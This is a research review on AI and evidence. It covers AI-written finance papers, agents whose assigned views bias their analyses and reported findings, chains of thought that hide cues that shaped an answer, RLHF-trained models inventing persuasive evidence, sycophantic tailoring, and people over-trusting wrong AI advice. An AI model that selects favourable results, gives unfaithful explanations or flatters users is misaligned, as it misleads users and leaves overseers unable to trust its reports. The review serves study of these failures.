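*Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2026), the version published in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, lists 95 signals in its abstract instead of 96, and the abstract gives no reason for the difference. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, Novy-Marx and Velikov used Claude Opus 4.1 to write four papers for each signal, producing 380 papers in roughly 12 hours. The totals of 288 and 380 therefore come from two rounds of writing about almost the same signals.

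The working paper does not establish that the AI-generated papers are indistinguishable from human work. Novy-Marx and Velikov assessed the writing themselves and found the proposed mechanisms plausible. They had noticed some invented references and planned to count them all, and to check whether each hypothesis matched the results. They were also considering asking finance professors whether the mechanisms made economic sense.

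The patterns had passed demanding statistical tests, but the explanations were produced on request. Several explanations of one pattern can each be partly true, but the process didn't check any of them. The patterns may not last either. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite a study by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, who found that return predictors keep only about half their power in new data, whether they come from peer-reviewed papers or mechanical searching. If the theories in published papers had helped identify more durable patterns, the published predictors should have done better.

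### Writing the hypothesis last

The name "Harking" is a pun on HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, which the psychologist Norbert Kerr described in 1998. A researcher who does this sees the results, thinks of a hypothesis that would explain them, and presents it as if it had come first. Because the hypothesis was written to match the results, there was no risk that they would contradict it. Readers who mistake it for a prediction made in advance will be more impressed by the match than they should be.

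Novy-Marx and Velikov point out that scientists have always formed hypotheses after seeing something puzzling. According to legend, Newton thought of gravity after watching an apple fall, but his theory also explained the tides and the motion of the planets. Novy-Marx and Velikov suggest judging an economic story partly by what it predicts beyond the finding it was written to explain.

Finance researchers were writing hypotheses after finding their results long before they had language models. Reviewers and editors encourage this by often asking for an "economic story" to go with a statistical finding. Velikov told Penn State that AI changes the scale of the practice.

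An author who can easily write many stories can keep the most convincing one. Suppose each story has a 10% chance of convincing a particular referee, independently of the others, and the author can tell which ones will. The chance that at least one will work is 27% with three stories and 88% with twenty. The referee sees only the chosen story and does not know how many the author discarded. If all twenty fit the results equally well, the chosen one may be more convincing only because it is well written or familiar.

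In practice the gain would be smaller, because stories from one language model are likely to resemble each other and authors cannot predict referees' judgments that well. Novy-Marx and Velikov showed that such papers are easy to produce, but they published all of theirs instead of selecting among them.

### Opposite conclusions from one dataset

A language model can also choose the statistical analysis that a story is meant to explain. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* with AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code. They gave the agents data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They assigned each agent one side of the debate in a short paragraph of its instructions, which also asked for a rigorous analysis but not for any particular result. Each agent ran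 100 analyses over ten rounds and reported one of them.

Agents given the pro-immigration paragraph tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those given the anti-immigration paragraph tended to report that it lowers support. The gap between the two groups' findings was 72% as large as the gap between researchers with opposing views in 42 human teams that had studied the same data.

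In one case, two agents found almost the same negative association between immigration and support. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and adjusted for them. As in the exercise example, the association could be explained by cause and effect or by a common cause.

Miao and colleagues also shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. The gap between the two sides shrank to 40% of its former size. Since there was no real effect to find, the remaining gap must have come from the agents' choices. On the original data, the two sides started with nearly identical results, which diverged as they tried different analyses. Choosing which analysis to report widened the gap further.

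A separate AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and Miao and colleagues based their results on those alone. They also gave each of 40 analyses to three statistically trained human reviewers, and a majority of the three passed the analysis in 31 cases (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed with each other, and they saw only summaries of the final analyses, with about as much detail as a journal reader would get. Passing therefore means only that a reader would probably not spot a serious mistake. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

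Assigning an opinion does not always have this effect. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the immigration question with 20 runs each of two agents, Claude Code and Codex. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies barely changed their average estimates. This may be because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the analyses in each run, while Miao and colleagues had each agent pick one. Alizadeh's team also compared the anti-immigration prompt with a neutral one instead of an opposing one, and used different language models.

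A direct instruction had a much larger effect on one of the agents. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Its estimates hardly changed, so someone who checked only those would have missed the change in its conclusions. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. In 12 of Claude Code's 20 runs, its plan did not say what would count as support, and at least 10 of those runs ended in support. It seldom loosened a standard it had stated.

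Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a similar pattern in 4,946 runs with three datasets and four language models. Agents declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, when the prompt openly encouraged them to search for favourable results than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Just calling the hypothesis plausible had a much smaller effect. An AI auditor that could read the full record of each run rejected more than half of the runs in which the prompt asked for confirmation, compared with about a fifth of the others. The prompts still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed.

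People may also give a language model finished results and ask what they mean. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) collected 480 model-written reports on four invented sets of results. Each prompt was neutral, asked for honesty, demanded harsh criticism or asked for signs of a meaningful effect. When the results showed a real effect, the demand for harsh criticism produced unjustified doubt about it in 29 of 30 reports. When a large study had found no effect, the request for signs of one changed the tone of 27 of 30 reports, but none got the conclusion wrong.

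The same request for good news produced errors in all 30 reports on a small, inconclusive study. Unexpectedly, most of them said too confidently that there was no effect, when the study was too small to tell. Asking for harsh criticism also distorted 21 of 30 reports on this study. In this experiment, asking for good news did not generally make the language model invent effects, but asking for criticism made it dismiss a real effect.

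One set of results contained an apparent effect that really came from response length. None of the 120 reports on it reached the wrong conclusion, but the summary already marked the effect as having failed a check for response length, so the language model did not have to identify the rival cause itself. Balani and Panda also used another language model to score the reports. They describe a study by Asher and colleagues in which coding agents refused direct requests for significant results but searched for them when the prompt described the task as reporting uncertainty.

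A user can also get different answers without asking for a particular one. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested one task on one dataset and found that repeated runs with the same settings gave different results. A researcher who reruns an analysis and keeps the answer he likes is selecting his results, even if every prompt was neutral. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) warns that researchers may not realise how much small changes in wording can alter their results.

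Researchers who use language models to label texts and then compare groups of them can choose among many models and prompts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that in 94.4% of comparisons with no true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Someone who tried every combination and reported the best result would find a false difference that often, but an honest researcher who tried only one would do so much less often.

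### Finding the story an analyst missed

Language models can also help people find other explanations for the same facts. An analyst who has thought only of exercise improving sleep could ask a model for other causal diagrams that would give the same survey results, and might well get the one in which better sleep leads to more exercise. An employer trying to correct a false belief about MBAs could ask for a list of possible common causes and look for data on each.

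AI agents sometimes suggest checks that people leave out of their plans. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the agents' research plans with those of 20 human teams that had studied the same question. In 90% of its plans, Claude Code proposed repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn, to see whether the result depended on any one country. Codex proposed this in 25% of its plans, and none of the human plans mentioned it. Every agent plan also included a comparison of different sources of immigration figures, and no human plan did. The human teams may have done more checks than they wrote down, since they ran nearly twice as many analyses as their plans implied.

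Miao and colleagues used their agents to map the range of results that one dataset could support. They gave some agents opposing views and others no view, kept every analysis that passed review, and ended up with 4,392 analyses of the immigration question. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. They then defined an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among all these analyses:

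m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as high, share with a result at least as low).

If researchers reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. The share was 13.5% among the human teams' results, and 40% among their statistically significant results. One team reported a negative effect so strong that it was unlikely to be due to sampling error, but only about 3% of the agents' analyses gave a result that extreme. These results suggest that people were selecting their results without help from AI. The agents' analyses cost about $100 in total, far less than recruiting dozens of research teams.

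An unusual result can still be correct, since most of the agents' analyses might share a mistake that only a rare one avoids. The m-value also depends on the language model and assigned views used to produce the comparison set, although 93% of the human results fell on the same side of 0.05 with a second set from Codex as with the original.

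## Why a convincing explanation need not be a faithful one

Researchers can test a chatbot's claim that exercise improves people's moods by randomly assigning some people to exercise. But a user has no comparable way to test the chatbot's explanation of why it gave a particular answer, because she can't see the computation that produced the answer.

A language model writes explanations the same way it writes answers, by repeatedly predicting a suitable next word from the text so far. It has learned from huge amounts of text what reasons people give for different kinds of answers, so it can usually produce reasons that sound right, whether or not they are the real reasons for its answer.

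*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced what happened inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Some parts of the model did something like looking up "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" in a table, while other parts calculated the sum. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add, but the explanation left out the lookup.

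Barez and colleagues trace much of this mismatch to the way language models work. A model runs many computations at once, and several can lead to the same answer, whereas a written explanation gives one sequence of steps. Most of the evidence for this comes from smaller language models. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation has to include the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but it doesn't have to list every computation.

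An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have helped produce it. Many newer language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give the answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, since each new word depends on the words before it, and many researchers treat it as a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and 21.7% built methods or safety arguments on that assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

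### Planting a cue

Researchers rarely know what caused a language model's answer, so they test explanations by supplying a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In the prompt's sample questions, they always put the correct option in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B on a new question, even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. Instead, the models gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

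In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had affected its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers could not treat length as a sign of faithfulness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases where language models denied seeing any hint while using one.

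A false account can include a lot of working. In another of Lindsey's examples, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote out several steps that led to 4, but internally it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce that answer.

### How much the rates vary

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 language models that anyone can download. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a cue and once with each of six cues that pointed to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. The sixth cue only moved the wrong answer to position A, so Young left it out of the main scoring. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning in each of these cases openly relied on the cue.

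| Cue | Changed answers | Reasoning openly relied on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

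The overall rate was 69.7%, and it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between language models. Larger ones did not do reliably better.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study, but it hadn't necessarily become more faithful. Young's cues were more explicit, his judge may have counted more kinds of mention, and the developers may have updated the system. A study by Chua and Evans found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

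The kind of cue can matter even more than the scoring. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. When a hint led to a correct answer, the person reading it would therefore almost never have learned about the hint. None of these figures measures how often language models explain themselves faithfully in general.

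People who read only the final answer see even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which the answer matched the wrong suggestion. Words related to the cue appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither place in 11.8%. The method was crude, because it searched for words such as "source" and "consistent", which long reasoning may contain for other reasons. But that does not easily explain why GPT-OSS-120B used none of the words in any of its 819 final answers, although they appeared in its reasoning 93% of the time.

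### Changing the question

A planted cue is only one possible influence on an answer, so an explanation can mention the cue and still be wrong about everything else. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can also be faithful without mentioning the cue. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) suggest a broader test, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict how the answer would change if the question did.

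In one example from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B described code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, claiming that the highest number was 9. A possible explanation is that the names "max" and "min" misled it, in which case neutral names should prevent the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Careless arithmetic would have sounded like an equally reasonable explanation, but it would have given no reason to expect that renaming would help.

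An explanation that passes this test identifies what affects the answer, but it may not describe the model's internal computation. The test also covers influences that nobody planted, which matters because progress with planted cues may not carry over to other cases. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for making explanations more faithful that gained 35 percentage points with planted cues but only 2 on more general questions.

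### When the written steps do the work

Written reasoning can be useful even if it leaves something out. Barez and colleagues give the example of a language model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use the explanation to check the diagnosis, but not to predict when the system will fail, because that depends on which cases it copies.

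On hard problems, the written steps may be part of the computation. A language model multiplying two long numbers may need to write down partial results and use them later. Researchers can test whether a model uses a step by deleting or changing it. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", so it evidently didn't need that step. Removing a partial result from a long multiplication would probably affect the answer more. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they change what follows, and argues that the difficulty of the task affects how much the reasoning matters.

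The best argument for reading a chain of thought is that a language model sometimes needs it to solve a problem, which suggests trusting it most in those cases. But the fact that writing helps doesn't prove that the words mean what they appear to. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which language models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Other models did about as well after training on corrupted reasoning as after training on correct reasoning. A more direct test is to delete or alter steps and see whether the answer changes, although a language model may also behave oddly just because the edited text is unlike anything it would write.

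Reasoning can also contain a mistake that the answer does not depend on. For example, a language model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 may write that the longest side is 16, then use the correct length, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. It gives the correct perimeter of 30, while someone who followed its written steps would get 33.

When a language model makes a mistake in its reasoning and doesn't acknowledge it, it is hard to tell whether the model knew about the mistake. Researchers tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) by having language models check their own reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked a step as illogical in all 13 questions where people had confirmed an unacknowledged error, but also in 40 of the other 56, so it may just have been marking steps as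 illogical too readily.

Barez and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to expect faithful explanations from a machine, even though people also give false accounts of why they did things. Their reason is that we can usually check a professional's reasons against documents and other evidence, whereas people often accept a chain of thought without checking it.

### Training that rewards looking right

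The tests above show that explanations can be unfaithful. Training on human approval helps explain why they can also be convincing. Developers ask people to rate a language model's answers, train a second program to predict the ratings, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the program rates highly. An error that raters don't notice doesn't lower an answer's rating. If a more persuasive argument leads raters to accept a wrong answer, training will favour that argument, whether or not anyone intended this.

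Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this training. They trained a small language model to answer questions about long texts by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They did so once with ratings of similar arguments and once with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the text and a bonus for being right.

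Training made the answers barely more accurate, but much more convincing when they were wrong. When the training used ratings of similar arguments, the readers accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. When it used ratings from Chatbot Arena, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In the first case, the readers' verdicts after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

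Before training, the language model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. One reader who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the statistics supported it. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so they had not become lazier.

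Wen and colleagues found something similar with computer programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs a language model wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards. The trained model's code was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed all the students' tests. The training here rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests rather than for real ratings, because people in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way.

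When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the language models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training in general. The language models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had little time, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current chatbots mislead people. But the results show that ordinary training can produce persuasive errors even when no one asks for them.

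### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy can arise in the same way. Wen and colleagues note that human raters often approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic. Suppose users with a mistaken view compare a reply that agrees with them and one that corrects them. If they choose the agreeable reply 60% of the time, training on their choices will favour agreement, even if they would all say they wanted the truth.

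Wen and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which a language model became more sycophantic after training to be helpful. Sharma's team also found that five leading AI assistants consistently moved towards answers users suggested. Training for approval is probably not the only cause, since language models also learn from text containing many examples of people agreeing with each other.

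A sycophantic answer misleads more easily if its explanation hides the reason for the agreement. In Young's study, when the professor's opinion changed the answer, the reasoning often gave other reasons for it. A user who had suggested the answer himself could easily mistake those reasons for independent support.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models clues about a user's outlook. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the clues suggested that the user was liberal or conservative. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's outlook, depending on how the clues were given. Some may have matched by chance, although Gemma and the other models had given noncommittal answers to the same questions without a clue.

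Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 language models recorded this less often when they had to infer the user's outlook from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when a summary stated it. They also recorded it less often when the clues came through a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message. Instructing the models to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer did not reliably help. An assistant that looks through someone's email may therefore be especially likely to tailor its answers without recording this in its reasoning.

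### False pictures of a classifier

Older methods of explaining AI measured the program instead of asking it for reasons, but they could mislead people too. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students what information a program should use to judge whether defendants were too risky to release on bail. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted the program to use previous time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a program that used race and gender but not jail time or missed court dates.

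Next, they searched for simple rules that would reproduce the program's verdicts. By choosing which factors the rules could use, they produced three explanations that each matched the program in at least 97% of cases. This was possible because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. As with the two diagrams of exercise and sleep, a close match with the data could not show which explanation was right.

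Each of 41 students saw either the real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the program enough to use it.

| What the students saw | Verdicts matched | Would trust the program |
|---|---|---|
| The real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

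Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but 9.1% is too far below 88% to dismiss. The students trusted the program despite a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's study shows that someone selling a biased program could give an explanation that was accurate about nearly every verdict but false about the reasons. It doesn't show how often honest developers would produce such an explanation, because they designed the most misleading one on purpose. Only one of six other students trusted the program when they could explore several explanations, including ones that set out how it treated people of different races and genders.

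## What wrong answers do when reasons are attached

Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot may have accepted it even without the reasons attached, because she expects chatbots to be right. To find out what the reasons add, researchers have to compare people who see only the wrong answer with people who see the same answer with reasons. Two series of experiments from 2026 did not make this comparison, but they show how readily people follow wrong answers in the form that chatbots usually give them.

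### Following wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven questions to which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one to each question, with a short rationale.

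Participants opened the chat for just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones, a difference of only about 13 percentage points.

The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because its wrong answers were tempting ones that many people give without any help. Those who worked alone got only 45.8% of the questions right. The figure also leaves out every question for which the participant never opened the chat. Accuracy over all the questions, a fairer measure of the harm, was 71.0% when the chatbot's answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. If people did as well with the chat closed as those who had no chatbot, those who opened it and got wrong advice were right only about 19% of the time.

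People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Some of this increase was justified, because good advice helped more than bad advice hurt, raising overall accuracy to about 51%. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, and was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to describe this pattern of adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Their main measure is whether participants gave the chatbot's answer, which doesn't show how carefully they considered it. Someone who read the rationale closely and found it convincing would be counted the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the rationale.

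A later experiment with 450 people suggests that many had not been checking. Shaw and Nave paid about half of them 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance of winning $20 more, and told them after every question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so their discernment was about 35 points instead of 8. If they had only learned that the chatbot was unreliable, they should have followed fewer of its correct answers too.

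Wrong advice still lowered accuracy. The paid group got 45.5% of questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on the one question each person had to answer without it. The group received both money and feedback, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped, and ordinary users seldom get either.

In an experiment with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered people's accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9%. Under the limit, they followed 67.4% of the correct answers they received and 72.3% of the wrong ones. This reversal could be due to chance, because the time limit's effect on the gap between the two rates was not statistically significant.

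### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants could have worked out the right answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked about details that people either remember or don't, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The 3,132 people in their five experiments each got six such questions and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose small visual details that people rarely describe online, because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got such details wrong.

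In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Three further experiments also measured accuracy. Some groups in these experiments earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In one of the three, with 843 people, the paid groups saw a reminder of this rule before every question.

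| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| AI available, no payment | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| AI available, payment for accuracy | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% |

Among unpaid participants, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer, and the other 17 from questions they would have got right. Across the three experiments, unpaid participants averaged 27.5% correct without AI and 9.2% with it.

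That 9.2% is about what someone would score by copying the AI. Its advice came from 18 stored replies, three for each question. Under the scoring rules, one reply was right (a green turtle) and another was arguably right (a white football kit, but with blue trim instead of red), so a person who copied every reply would have scored between 6% and 11%. Capraro told IBM Think that participants seemed to be leaving the judgement entirely to the AI instead of treating it as a second opinion. IBM Think noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

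One of the experiments also asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with access to the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Unpaid participants lost nothing by answering wrongly, so they had no reason to decline if the AI offered any answer. When participants could win or lose 10 cents, answering made sense if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. The paid participants with access to the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so answering was a reasonable choice for them. Their mistake was being that confident about an obscure detail because a chatbot had given them an answer.

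Even that mistake is easier to understand given how well other systems do. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the vehicle question wrong, though they often answered the others correctly. But participants got no feedback, so the experiments don't test whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily with an AI they had seen make mistakes.

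The advice affected people even when they had not asked for it. In the last experiment, with 853 people, the AI's reply appeared automatically beside each question. Without payment, people who saw the replies declined 1% of questions, compared with 35% for those who saw none, and their accuracy was 7%, compared with 27%.

Many of the stored replies included invented supporting details. According to one, the pirate ship in an Asterix film has a crocodile on its bow, in keeping with the film's Egyptian setting. Another described a character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* as having a wavy hairstyle popular in the 1930s, when the film takes place. These details may have made the answers more believable, but no group saw the answers without them.

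### Adding reasons to a false verdict

Danry and colleagues compared AI verdicts with and without reasons, using news headlines. Their 589 participants each rated 20 headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. One group saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while the other also saw reasons, beginning "This is false because". Both groups saw some correct verdicts and some incorrect ones.

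| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a bare false verdict | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding reasons | +0.32 | −0.72 |

A false verdict here means calling a false headline true or a true headline false. In both cases, adding reasons increased the verdict's effect by a little less than half, so most of the damage came from the verdict itself. The scale runs only four points from end to end, so 0.72 is a considerable shift for a few sentences to produce. Correct verdicts moved people towards the truth, with or without reasons.

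Because Danry and colleagues randomly assigned who saw reasons, the reasons very likely caused the difference. It is less clear which feature of the reasons had this effect. People might respond to the mere presence of a reason, as the photocopier experiment illustrated, and the study had no group that saw an empty reason, such as "This is false because it is not true".

But Danry and colleagues did find that logically invalid reasons were less credible and less effective, which suggests that readers paid some attention to the content. An explanation is logically invalid when its claims, even if true, would not support the verdict. Suppose an AI system calls a headline about a new tax false because the newspaper that printed it has changed owners. Even if the newspaper did change owners, that has no bearing on the tax. To classify the explanations, they broke each one into premises and a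 conclusion and checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

They conclude that teaching people to reason logically would help protect them. It should help with arguments like the one about the newspaper, but it will do less against a valid argument based on an invented fact. If an AI system calls the headline false because parliament voted the tax down last week, the logic is fine, and a reader has to know or look up how parliament voted to catch the error.

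Distrust of AI may not protect people much from the reasons either. False verdicts given without reasons had more influence on participants who trusted AI, and Shaw and Nave also found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong advice. But Danry and colleagues found no sign that trust changed how much influence the reasons added. Someone wary of AI might discount a verdict because it came from an AI, but still judge an argument by its content. The data are too weak to establish this, because failing to find a difference between trusting and wary readers does not show that they responded equally.

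Participants' scores on questions like the bat-and-ball question made no significant difference to how false verdicts affected them, whether or not the verdicts came with reasons. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, however, people who did better on a short intelligence test resisted wrong advice more. The tasks may explain the difference, since careful thought can reveal that a ball costs 5 cents but not whether an event in the news took place.

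The explanations came from GPT-3, a 2020 language model far less capable than current ones, but Danry and colleagues selected its better outputs. They generated five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines, ranked them by how closely they matched the headline and how little they repeated themselves, and discarded more after checking the facts and logic. This left one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. A reader who asked GPT-3 for a single explanation would often have received a worse one, though a newer model might well produce something more convincing on the first attempt.

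Participants revised their ratings immediately, without being able to look anything up or question the AI as they could in a conversation. The results therefore show the immediate effect of one short explanation.

### Do false reasons persuade more than honest ones?

Danry and colleagues also claim that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones do. They measured how far participants' ratings moved after reading an explanation. Deceptive explanations moved ratings 0.40 points further than honest ones for true headlines, and 0.29 points further for false ones. If they are right, honest explanations from the same AI system could not undo the damage, even if they were equally common.

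However, the comparison depends heavily on what people believed at the start. Suppose a reader rates a true headline 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. An honest explanation can raise her rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one can lower it by as much as 3. If each explanation moves her rating half as far as it can, the honest one raises it by 0.5 points and the deceptive one lowers it by 1.5. The deceptive explanation then appears three times as powerful, even though the two are equally persuasive.

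The same thing happens with a false headline that a reader already doubts. Whenever people start out roughly right, falsehoods have more room to shift their ratings. Comparing only readers who started at 3, the middle of the scale, would remove the problem. So would measuring each shift as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction.

The measure also ignores direction, so someone who finds an explanation so poor that she moves her rating the opposite way counts as persuaded. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, so they may have chosen it after seeing the data. They suggest that novelty and emotion, which could also help false news spread, may make deceptive explanations more persuasive, but they did not test this. Deceptive explanations may be more persuasive, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The finding that reasons strengthen a false verdict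 is much better supported, because it comes from comparing the same false verdicts with and without reasons.

### Similar trust in right and wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, consider an attacker who keeps an AI system's wrong answer but rewrites the explanation to be more convincing. An attacker might do this by tampering with the software that delivers a medical or financial assistant's text to users. To test how well this could work, Fan and colleagues showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an answer and an explanation written by a language model. Thirty answers were wrong and ten were right. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what that trust was based on.

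| What participants said their trust was based on | Share of wrong answers | Share of correct answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

In most of the remaining cases, people gave their general trust in AI as the reason. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on the explanation can't tell that an answer is wrong.

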